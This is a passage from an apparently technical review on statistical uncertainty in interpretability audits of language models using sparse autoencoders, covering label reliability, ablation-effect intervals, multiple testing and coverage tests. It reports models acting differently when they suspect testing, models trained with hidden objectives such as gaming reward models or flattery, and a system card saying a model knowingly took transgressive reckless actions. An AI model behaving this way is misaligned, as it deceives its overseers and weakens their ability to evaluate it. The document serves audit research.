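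It also leaves open how far the misfit, $Q$, may rise. With 1,000 images and 2,048 activations, $Q$ would be about two million. PMF's smallest standard limit on the rise is 4. Paatero and colleagues thought a limit of 1% might suit some air data, which here would be about 20,000. Without rotational ambiguity, the 1% limit gives intervals about 70 times as wide as the limit of 4. The smaller limit is almost certainly too strict, because the residuals are not independent noise. The auditor would have to set the limit by fitting separate parts of the data, as Paatero and colleagues suggested for air data.

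### How many concepts to extract

The number of concepts is usually the researcher's choice. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) extracted 36 factors from each block of layers in the network, 720 in all, and left most of those in later layers unexplained. The semi-NMF study of language models also sets the number in advance.

*A Neural Network for Determination of Latent Dimensionality in Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2020) describes existing methods for choosing the number of features as mostly heuristic. It proposes a classifier trained on the factorizations of 58,660 matrices whose true number of features was known. The classifier recovered the accepted number in two standard image collections. An auditor would need to test it on simulated matrices that resemble activations before relying on it. A network may also have no true number of concepts to recover.

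With 1,000 images, 2,048 activations and 20 concepts, Q-expected is 2,048,000 − 20 × 3,048 = 1,987,040. This is positive, unlike for an SAE with more features than dimensions, but comparing it with $Q$ requires the same missing uncertainties. The auditor can still use the other evidence that Brown and colleagues used in Sacramento, such as the improvement in fit and the number of swaps. For an audit finding, the auditor can also check whether the concept's contribution $c_k$ stays within its interval when the factorization has a few more or fewer concepts.

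## Uncertainty in a feature's label and in its effect on behaviour

An audit finding usually names a feature and describes its effect on the model's answers. Both the name and the described effect can be wrong even if the feature's direction reappears in every retrained SAE. Feature 4,512, the invented suspicion feature, might respond to exam questions rather than suspicion. Its effect might look large only because the auditors used too few prompts, or because they searched thousands of features and reported the one with the largest effect.

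### Naming factors and naming features

PMF analysts name a factor partly from its tracer species, the chemicals that point to one kind of source. They also compare its whole profile with reference profiles measured at the source, for example in diesel exhaust. Finally, they check the timing of its contributions, as with the commuting-time peaks in Las Vegas.

Auditors use the passages on which a feature fires most strongly to label it, much as analysts use tracer species to identify a pollution source. Auditors have no good equivalent of a reference profile, because nobody can isolate a concept such as suspicion and record the activations it produces. A concept activation vector (CAV) calculated from labelled examples comes closest, but it also reflects whatever else those examples have in common. (This comparison is an inference.) Auditors therefore depend heavily on tests of how well a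 label predicts where the feature fires.

### How automatic labelling works

Large dictionaries have too many features for people to label by hand, so auditors give a language model, the explainer, some passages on which a feature fires strongly and have it write a short label. Another language model, the scorer, uses the label to predict where the feature fires. The label's score is higher when these predictions are more accurate.

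To find out whether such scores are repeatable, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one part of this procedure at a time. They worked with SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, and usually tested about 250 features. They compared four scores:

- Simulation: the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths.
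- Detection: the scorer separates passages on which the feature fires from passages on which it doesn't. The score is an AUROC, so 0.5 is chance.
- Fuzzing: the scorer judges whether the highlighted words in a passage are the ones that fit the label. This is also an AUROC.
- Purity: the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the label, and the score is high if the feature fires most strongly on passages that clearly do.

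They varied the text collection, the sample of passages given to the explainer, the explainer itself and the wording of the label. For each feature, they drew five random samples of 10 passages from the 100 on which it fired most strongly.

Their main measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

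Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between different features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score when the procedure changes. An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score, and an ICC near 0 means the score provides almost no information about the feature. They consider values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or more good. The table gives their results for Pythia-160M, with 95% intervals.

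| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.09) | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.21) | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.15) | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.19) |
| Sample of passages | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.18 (0.13 to 0.23) | 0.35 (0.28 to 0.41) | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.04) |
| Explainer | 0.57 (0.36 to 0.73) | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.85) | 0.30 (−0.13 to 0.65) | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.63) |
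| Wording | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.93) | 0.82 (0.70 to 0.90) | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.50) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.75) |

Rewording a label made little difference to simulation and detection scores, so they seem to depend on what the label means. Fuzzing scores were much more sensitive to wording. Changing the collection of text made every score unreliable. Some of this reflects real differences between texts, because a feature may respond to something that is common on web pages and rare in code. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, two collections of general text.

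### Why the choice of passages matters so much

Van der Ben and colleagues report that the choice of which ten passages the explainer sees, which shouldn't affect a label's score, accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M. The design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. The detailed results in their appendix give a share of 50% for the choice of passages, with an interval from 46% to 54%. The shares for the four procedural choices and the SAE design add up to about 100%, so they apparently leave out the variance between features.

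The best-scoring features also changed from one draw to the next. Van der Ben and colleagues compared top-ten lists by the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. On Pythia-160M, the overlap for simulation was 0.8 times the level expected by chance, or fewer than one shared feature per pair of lists. The overlap was 1.7 times chance for purity and 2.1 times for detection, and all three intervals include chance level. Only fuzzing was clearly above chance, at 6.2 times. An auditor who inspected the ten features with the best simulation scores would mostly see features that ranked highly because of chance variation between draws.

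Labels could vary much less than their scores. For one feature, all five draws produced nearly the same label, about algebraic equations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 every time. Auditors therefore can't judge a score's reliability by checking whether repeated labels agree.

Some of the instability may be specific to this experiment. The average simulation score on Pythia-160M was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If the draws were independent for each feature, averages over 239 features should agree to within a few hundredths, so something must have moved the scores of many features together. Such a shift lowers the version of the ICC that the study applied to draws, and can make it negative. Without the shift, the ICC for simulation would be about 0.1, which is still poor, according to a rough calculation from the published averages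 and standard deviations. The study also used only one scorer and one layer of each model.

The ICC is less useful for auditing a single feature, because it also depends on how much features differ from one another. Detection scores differed little between features, so even a small error gives a low ICC. The same published figures imply a standard error of about 0.05 for one detection score and 0.35 for one simulation score. The average detection score of 0.62 would then be a little over two standard errors above chance.

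Averaging several draws helps if the ICC is above zero. If one draw has an ICC of $\rho$, a standard formula gives the ICC for the average of $m$ draws:

$$\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Detection would need 14 draws to reach 0.75 and fuzzing 6, but no number of draws would make a score with an ICC of zero reliable.

The uncertainty in a label's score also depends on the number of test passages. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports label scores averaged over 100 neurons with 95% intervals, such as 0.51 to 0.61 for a small model without sparsity, but each neuron's label was tested on only 20 passages. The paper's main model averaged 0.866, or about 17 correct answers out of 20. For a single neuron, 17 correct answers out of 20 gives a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.97.

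### Reporting more than one label

Auditors can use a bootstrap to find a set of plausible labels for a feature. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, resampled their test data 100 times and each time chose the best label from a fixed list. They then added labels to the set, most frequent first, until it covered at least 95 of the 100 results. They tested this on neurons in an image model, but the method also applies to SAE features.

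Suppose "suspicion of being tested" is the best label for feature 4,512 in 70 resamples, "exam question" in 27 and other labels in 3. The set contains the first two labels, and the auditor should report both.

Yan and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right label. The bound requires the right label to be on the list and to fit the feature better than every other label by a fixed margin. The proof also assumes that the resamples are independent, but they all come from the same test data. If those data are unusual, every resample can lead to the same mistake, so it is safer to treat the 95 out of 100 as a measure of stability than as a coverage rate.

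Searching a longer list of labels adds uncertainty, but only slowly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured accuracy of every label on a list of length $C$ is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2C/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value, where $n$ is the number of test passages. With 10,000 passages and $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is 1.4 percentage points for a single label and 2.3 points for a list of 1,000.

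Rare concepts are a bigger problem. If one passage in 1,000 expresses suspicion, 10,000 passages contain about ten examples. Accuracy is almost useless here, because a feature that never fires agrees with the label "suspicion" on 99.9% of passages. Auditors could instead measure recall, the share of the ten examples on which the feature fires. But with so few examples, recall has a margin of error of 43 points, even for one label. Auditors would need far more examples of suspicion to support that label.

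### Plausible labels for untrained networks

A label can correctly predict where a feature fires even if the model never learned the concept the label names. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each SAE and used fuzzing as their main score. Trained and random models often had similar scores, although the gap was wider for small models. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector.

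The control suggests why. A network with random weights still turns each word into a fairly consistent pattern of activations, so an SAE can learn features that fire on particular words, and those are easy to label. In one random model, a feature that fired on the word "papers" was labelled as relating to written documents. In another, a feature fired on "Stark", as in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but its label described people or entities with authority over something, which sounds much more abstract than what the feature detects.

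Heap and colleagues measured how narrow each feature was by the entropy of its activity across tokens, which is zero if the feature fires on only one token. Features in random models tended to have lower entropy than those in trained models. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features there are more abstract. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores often fail to reveal the difference between trained and random models, not that SAEs find nothing more in the trained ones.

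An auditor could also label features from a copy of the audited model that has random weights. If a third of those labels scored at least as well as the label for feature 4,512, that label's score would be weak evidence that the audited model had learned a concept of being tested. The auditor could also check whether the feature fires on test-like prompts that don't contain words such as "test" or "exam".

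### Measuring what a feature does

To measure a feature's effect, auditors change its strength while the model runs. In ablation, they set the strength to zero or to a fixed average. In patching, they replace it with the strength that the feature had on another prompt, such as the same request without any signs of a test. They leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place, so the activations change only along the feature's direction. The effect on prompt $i$ is

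$$\Delta_i = y_i^{\text{changed}} - y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is an output such as the probability that the model refuses.

Where a feature fires is a poor guide to its effect on the model's behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked features by how their activity related to the answer. Ablating the top feature hardly changed the probability, but ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

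They selected this example after seeing the main results, but the broader evidence supports the same conclusion. They ablated single features in four models, on tasks such as recalling facts and doing arithmetic. A linear probe, fitted to the feature's activity at the end of the prompt, correctly predicted the direction of the effect in only 17% to 35% of cases. Accuracy was low partly because many features fire only earlier in the prompt. For those features, the probe predicts no change, which counted as an error.

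A gradient-based prediction, which multiplies the planned change in activations by the output's sensitivity to those activations, was right in 91% to 97% of cases. It takes one backward pass per prompt, so auditors can use it to screen many features. But it is an approximation for small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered the models with five times a feature's highest observed strength, the effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Auditors should therefore confirm a reported effect by ablating the feature.

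### Lessons from circuits

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) is the most detailed study of how much such effects vary, but it covers circuits rather than SAE features. A circuit is a set of connections between parts of a model that together carry out a task. Each connection's score is the difference between a patched run and a normal one, so it is the same kind of quantity as $\Delta_i$.

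Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: identifying an indirect object, matching a verb to its subject, and completing a date with a later year. For each task and model, they made 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts and searched for the circuit again on each one.

Circuits from different resamples had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections. The index was 0.790 for newly generated data sets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. The lower index for resamples is surprising because two resamples should differ about as much as two new data sets of the same size. The new data sets may have been larger or more uniform. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling circuits stable only if their index reaches 0.8 under the bootstrap.

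The effects of single connections look easier to estimate. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error would be 5% of the average. A fast gradient approximation was noisier, and its standard deviation often exceeded the average.

Much of the instability in circuits probably comes from the step that selects which connections to keep, because a small change in a connection's score can add or remove it. Some of the Llama circuits had only three to twelve connections, so adding or removing one or two makes a large difference.

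The same reasoning applies to SAE features, though the numbers may differ. A list of the 20 features with the largest effects is likely to be as fragile as a circuit, but an auditor may be able to estimate the average effect of one preselected feature quite precisely. Circuits also changed when Méloux and colleagues altered the amount of noise used to corrupt the prompts. Auditors should likewise report results from zero ablation, mean ablation and patching separately, because each method compares the model with a different alternative.

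### An interval for an ablation effect

The procedure suggested below accounts for variation in both prompts and SAEs. It is based on standard statistics but has no known published trial on SAE features.

1. Choose the feature, the output and the type of ablation before looking at the evaluation prompts.
2. Run each prompt with and without the ablation, and record the difference.
3. Group prompts written from the same template. Resample whole groups with replacement, for example 2,000 times, and take the middle 95% of the average effects.
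4. Find the matching feature in SAEs trained from other seeds, and repeat the measurement on the same prompts.
5. Combine the variation between templates with the variation between SAEs.

Suppose that ablating feature 4,512 makes the model an average of 6 percentage points more likely to comply with harmful requests over 200 prompts, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the prompts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4 to 8 points.

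But suppose the prompts come from 20 templates, with 10 prompts each, and effects within a template have an ICC of 0.3. The variance of the average is then $1 + (10-1)\times 0.3 = 3.7$ times as large, and the interval widens to about 2 to 10 points. Resampling whole templates accounts for this correlation automatically.

With $T$ templates and $R$ SAEs, a simple way to include the variation between SAEs is

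$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{s_T^2}{T} + \frac{s_R^2}{R}.$$

Here $s_T^2$ is the variance between templates after averaging over the SAEs, and $s_R^2$ is the variance between SAEs after averaging over the templates. The formula slightly overestimates the uncertainty because it counts some of the variation twice. If the average over five SAEs is still 6 points, with a standard deviation of 3 points between SAEs, the interval becomes about 1 to 11 points. Bootstrapping so few SAEs would be unreliable. With three, it would understate the SAEs' contribution to the variance by a third.

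Which interval to report depends on the claim. If the claim is about removing this particular direction, the auditor needs only the interval from the prompts. If it is about a suspicion feature that any new SAE should contain, the interval should also include the variation between SAEs. That interval still leaves out SAEs with no matching feature, so the auditor should report the reappearance rate beside it. It also helps to ablate randomly chosen features that are about equally strong on the same prompts and compare the results, because any large change to the activations might affect the answers.

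### Searching thousands of features

These intervals are too narrow if the auditor chose the feature because of its effect on the same prompts. Suppose auditors ablate all 16,384 features in a dictionary and report the largest effect. If no feature had any effect, about 820 would still be significant at the 5% level. The largest measured effect would typically be about four standard errors from zero. Its ordinary 95% interval would run from about two to six standard errors and exclude the true value of zero.

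The simplest remedy is to choose the feature using one set of prompts and measure it on another. The ordinary interval is then valid because the new prompts did not influence the choice. Guo and colleagues used 7,063 prompts for selection and 1,755 for evaluation. Auditors should keep all prompts from a template in the same set. Otherwise, a quirk of the template could affect both the choice and the measurement.

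If there are too few prompts to split, auditors can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of features. For 16,384 features, this raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.96 to 4.67 standard errors, making every interval 2.4 times as wide. The chance that all the intervals contain their true values is then at least 95%. Splitting the prompts in half makes the interval only about 1.4 times as wide, so it is usually the better choice if the feature fires often enough in both halves.

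Auditors who want to report a list of features can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of the list that is wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure starts with each feature's p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the feature did nothing. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{kq}{m},$$

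and reports the first $k$ features. With $q = 0.1$, on average at most 10% of the reported features should be false. Guo and colleagues used this procedure within each task to choose candidates. Its standard guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence, but SAE features can depend on one another in other ways.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* addresses this dependence with Model-X knockoffs, a method that creates an artificial copy of each feature. The copy reproduces the feature's correlations with the other features but contains no extra information about the outcome. The method selects only features that predict the outcome clearly better than their copies. The features need not be independent, but the copies are only as accurate as the model of how the features vary together. The method tests only whether a feature's activity predicts an outcome,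 so auditors would still have to ablate the selected features to measure their effect on behaviour.

A correction has to cover every analysis that could have produced the finding. If auditors tried four layers, three SAEs per layer and two kinds of ablation, they searched about 393,000 effects, and the Bonferroni multiplier rises from 4.67 to 5.3. Testing on held-out prompts accounts for all of these searches, as long as the auditors don't choose another feature after seeing the result.

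## Checking that the intervals contain the truth

The intervals suggested so far for SAE features are based on statistical formulas or on analogies with PMF. No one can know whether they are calibrated without testing them on data with known answers. The PMF bootstrap's nominal 90% intervals, for example, contained only 56% of the true values in one simulated data set.

### The procedure

An auditor can run a coverage test in five steps:

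1. Create data with known answers, by simulating activations from a chosen dictionary or by planting a behaviour in a real model.
2. Run the whole audit on those data, including the choice of dictionary size, the SAE training and the search for the feature.
3. Count how many of the intervals contain the true value.
4. If the share is below the stated confidence, look for the cause and correct or widen the intervals.
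5. Test the new intervals on fresh data.

The second step is easy to cut short. If the auditor starts with the right dictionary size or the right feature, the test leaves out the errors that come from choosing it.

Three kinds of test are available, and each can check different claims.

| Test | What the auditor knows | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated activations | Every feature's direction and strength | Intervals for directions, strengths and firing rates |
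| Planted behaviour | The behaviour, but not the features behind it | Conclusions about behaviour |
| Held-out seeds and prompts | The results on the runs or prompts left out | Predictions of reproducibility |

### When 45 of 60 intervals contain the truth

Suppose an auditor runs ten simulations and looks for ten features in each. The SAEs recover six in each simulation, and 45 of the 60 nominal 90% intervals contain the feature's true firing rate, so coverage is 75%. Coverage excludes the 40 features that the SAEs missed, because they have no interval. The auditor should therefore also report that only 45 of the 100 features got a correct interval.

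If the 60 intervals are independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for their coverage is 62% to 85%. Bad luck is unlikely to explain this result, since intervals with a true coverage of 90% would do this badly in only about one in 1,500 tests. But intervals from the same simulation share an SAE, so they tend to fail together. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the 60 intervals carry as much information as 30 independent ones, and the confidence interval widens to roughly 57% to 87%, which still excludes 90%.

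The auditor should therefore stop calling these 90% intervals and look at the 15 misses. If the true rate lies above the upper limit in 14 of them, the estimates are biased, perhaps by absorption, and the auditor should correct the bias before widening the intervals. If the misses fall evenly on both sides, the intervals are too narrow. For normally distributed errors, 75% coverage means they need to be 1.43 times as wide. Because the coverage is uncertain, the right factor could be from about 1.1 to 1.9.

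Another way to find the factor does not assume normal errors. For each interval, the auditor divides the error of the estimate by half the interval's width:

$$s_i = \frac{|\hat\theta_i - \theta_i|}{w_i}.$$

For each interval, $s_i = |\hat\theta_i - \theta_i| / w_i$, where $\hat\theta_i$ is the estimate, $\theta_i$ is the true value and $w_i$ is the half-width. An interval centred on its estimate contains the true value if $s_i$ is at most 1. The auditor sorts the 60 values of $s_i$ and takes the 55th smallest, because 90% of 61 is 54.9, which rounds up to 55. If that value is 1.6, the auditor should make every interval 1.6 times as wide.

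The factor was chosen to fit these 60 intervals, so it needs to be tested on new simulations. Measuring coverage near 90% to within 3 percentage points requires about 380 independent intervals. If the widened interval for a 3% firing rate runs from 0% to 10%, the method is too imprecise to give the auditor a useful estimate of that rate.

### Simulated activations

Only simulations supply a true dictionary for comparison, as the survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out. The largest standard test is *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which uses 768-dimensional activations generated from 16,384 known features, about 34 of them active at a time. Two-thirds of the features form trees, in which a specific feature can fire only if its more general parent does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their SAEs only 4,096 features because they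 expect real models to have more features than any SAE can hold.

They measured how well each SAE feature detects its closest true feature by the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the SAE feature's firings that are correct. The best SAE design averaged about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.974 on the most common features, so the activations contained information the SAEs did not use. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the same kind of data, and the average cosine similarity between matched learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

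Recovery can be far worse for rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and L0. When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits active features across a whole batch of inputs instead of for each input, recovered three of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common features. All four designs still explained about 71% of the variance.

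An auditor therefore needs to run the coverage test on the SAE design used in the audit, with simulated features about as rare as the one under study. The usual scores on real activations cannot replace this test. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some weights held at or near random values, and the best of these scored almost as well for automatic labels as fully trained SAEs (0.87 against 0.90).

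These benchmarks measure recovery and not the coverage of intervals, but their results suggest how intervals could fail. If a feature's true firing rate is $p$, the measured rate will be about

$$p \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

If the true rate is 3% and the SAE feature has 80% recall and 90% precision, the feature fires on 2.67% of prompts. On 1,000 prompts, the standard 95% interval would be about 1.7% to 3.7%, which contains the true rate. On 100,000 prompts, it would be 2.6% to 2.8%, which excludes it. Coverage can fall as the auditor adds prompts, so the test should use as many prompts as the audit.

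Simulations can also show that a score measures the wrong thing. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features and scored it on standard benchmarks. On spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting SAE features removes an unwanted association from a classifier, the perfect SAE ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Even a perfectly calibrated interval for this score could therefore mislead an auditor about an SAE's quality.

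A coverage test should include a control that is expected to fail, such as an SAE with random weights. *SharedSAE* (2026) included such a control when testing whether several models can share one dictionary. The shared dictionary recovered the 512 planted concepts as well as separate matching did, but recovery collapsed in the control without sharing.

Such tests take fairly little compute. Training one SAE on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single H100 processor, so training 60 would take less than a day.

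### Models with a planted behaviour

Researchers can also train a real model to have a hidden objective or quirk and ask auditors to find it. In an auditing game (Marks and colleagues, 2025), teams investigated a model with the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the systems that grade answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. SAEs were one of several techniques the teams used. With only four teams, the exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

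Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and then listed ten guesses. This list works like an interval, and its coverage is the share of lists that include the true behaviour. Coverage was 35.5% when the investigator could only chat with the model and 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated varied text for the model to continue. SAEs helped little overall, but on one model that opposed AI regulation they raised the investigator's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16.

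Coverage also depended on how the behaviour was trained into the model. Averaged over the tools, it was 51% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22% for the hardest. Such gaps could arise because some models show the behaviour more often than others. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *The Model Organism Lottery* by training models to show the same quirk about equally often. They used three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food. A tool that describes activations in words identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases in directly trained models, but in only 16.3% in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. They left SAEs out of their main comparison because they found little valid signal from them. They advise against drawing conclusions from any single test model.

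In both studies, the auditors know the behaviour but not the features that produce it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) come closer to a known mechanism in *Pando* by training 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by random rules, each based on one to four of ten input fields. For example, a rule might depend on the level of oversight and the estimated risk. An investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, tools based on gradients improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAEs gave no reliable benefit. When the models explained their rules truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that reads activations. A test of SAE evidence should therefore include a comparison with prompting alone.

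Because the rules are known, an auditor could use these models to check intervals for the effect of changing an input field. But Zhong and colleagues do not assume that the model stores its rule as an explicit decision tree, so the true feature directions remain unknown.

Planted behaviours are better suited to testing stated probabilities. An auditor could say how likely each guess is to be right, then compare those probabilities with how often the guesses were right. The auditor should count behaviours rather than runs. The 56 models of Sheshadri and colleagues give 896 runs per tool, but these cover only 14 behaviours.

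Planted behaviours also may not represent natural ones well. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a test model should show the behaviour reliably and stay about as capable as the original. It lists five properties for evaluating such models and says that Marks and colleagues reported only one of them, how often the behaviour occurs. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

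### Held-out seeds and prompts

An auditor can test predicted reappearance rates on the audited model by training an SAE from a new seed and counting how many features reappear. But a predictor that passes this test on one model may fail on another, as the single-run stability predictor did on GPT-2 before rescaling. The test also can't detect an error that every run repeats.

For ablation effects, the auditor can treat a large collection of, say, 100,000 prompts as the whole population. The average effect over the collection is then the true value, and the auditor checks how often intervals computed from random samples of 200 prompts contain it. This tests whether the intervals correctly account for the uncertainty from sampling prompts, and it doesn't require a true dictionary.

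Treating a second small sample as the truth is a mistake, because that sample has its own error. When two independent samples are the same size, a correct 90% interval from one contains the other's average only about 75% of the time, so a calibrated method should succeed in about 45 out of 60 cases. To predict the second average with 90% confidence, the interval must be $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide.

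### What conformal prediction can guarantee

Taking the 55th of 60 values is an example of conformal prediction, a way to build intervals or sets of answers with guaranteed coverage. The usual version, which *Sparse Activations as Conformal Predictors* (2025) describes, starts with $n$ calibration examples whose answers are known. The auditor gives each example a score for how wrong the method was. For an error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold $q$ is the score with rank

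$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. The set for a new case contains every answer that would score at most $q$, and it includes the true answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. It doesn't require normally distributed errors or a correct model. A finite threshold can guarantee 99% confidence only if there are at least 99 calibration examples. With 60, the most it can guarantee is 60/61, or 98.4%.

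The method suits outputs that someone can check. *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses it to give each input a set of concepts, after calibrating on inputs whose concepts are known. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) produces sets of class labels, and an empty set indicates that the input resembles none of the classes. An auditor could ask people to mark which of several hundred prompts look like tests, then use those labels to build sets with guaranteed coverage for new prompts from the same pool. This can't be done for an SAE's decoder vectors in a real model, because the true directions needed for calibration are unknown.

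Even where the guarantee holds, it applies only to average coverage across prompts. If 3% of prompts look like tests, the sets could be wrong for all of them and still have 97% coverage overall. Calibrating separately on test-like prompts would fix this. Selection is a second problem, because an auditor who picks feature 4,512 because it looks alarming can't treat it as exchangeable with calibration features drawn at random.

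Exchangeability fails most seriously when the calibration examples come from other models. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss of coverage using the total variation distance between the calibration and test distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For independent examples with equal weights, the loss is at most about twice the average distance. A distance of 0.02 could reduce a 90% guarantee to 86%, and a distance of 0.45 would leave no guarantee. An auditor has no reliable way to measure this distance between small test models and a new frontier model.

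Giving similar models more weight could help. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes such weights for data that change over time, but warns that they reduce the effective number of examples and make coverage more variable. The auditor would also have to know which models are similar. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principle for deciding what counts as a representative sample of language models. Exchangeability is most plausible for new models made with the same recipe as the calibration models. The distilled models of Szablewski and colleagues show how much results can change with the recipe.

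### Simulations that share the SAE's assumptions

Simulated activations are usually sums of fixed directions, which is also what an SAE assumes. If real activations follow curves, or if features change one another's directions, the simulation leaves out the errors this causes, and coverage will be higher in simulation than on real activations. Paatero and colleagues warn that PMF's displacement intervals are too short when modelling errors are present.

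Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that their benchmark is a lower bound: a design that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work on a real model. This is a good reason to take failures in simulation seriously, but it doesn't show that a design that succeeds in simulation will work on a real model. They accept that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns", and that nobody knows how many features to simulate or how strongly to correlate them.

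A better reply is to simulate features that deliberately break the assumptions, such as features that curve or that fire only together, and to report the lowest coverage along with the coverage under ideal conditions. Small changes to a simulation can greatly change its results. When Chanin varied the synthetic model, the correlation between the spurious-correlation score and the SAEs' true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

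The auditor can also plant a known feature in real activations by adding a chosen vector at selected tokens before training the SAE. The rest of the data then keeps the model's real structure, including structure that nobody has thought to simulate. This proposal combines the two kinds of test, and there is no known published trial of it with intervals. Its weakness is that the planted feature is still a single direction, and the model never learned to use it.

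*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) defines concepts from the input, such as "actor" as the subject of a sentence, without assuming a direction. Researchers then know exactly which sentences contain the concept, however the model represents it. An auditor could use such concepts to check whether intervals for detection error rates contain the true rates. Suspicion of being tested is a state of the model, so the auditor can't determine it from the prompt in the same way.

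## Writing an audit finding with its uncertainty

AI developers publish much of what they learn from a model's activations in system cards, the documents on testing that accompany a new model. Some cards now report how often a model seems to have a particular thought. Readers can usually work out the sampling error of such a number, but they have more trouble telling how much it depends on the tool that produced it.

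### How current audits report what they find

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes white-box analyses, which examine the model's internals as well as its answers. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to find the features that affected behaviour. The feature labels included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". A companion page, *Overview*, reports that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from a behavioural audit of 2,300 sessions. If the sessions were independent and all were included in that percentage, the sampling error is about two percentage points either way. That margin doesn't include mistakes in detecting the private thoughts.

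Other findings come without a number. Anthropic wrote in the summary of its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that its interpretability analyses "indicate" that the model knows, while taking some reckless actions, that they are transgressive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a small drop in factual accuracy as "within error bars". The same card puts the white-box analyses under the reliability of the alignment assessment, which suggests that Anthropic uses them partly to check its behavioural tests.

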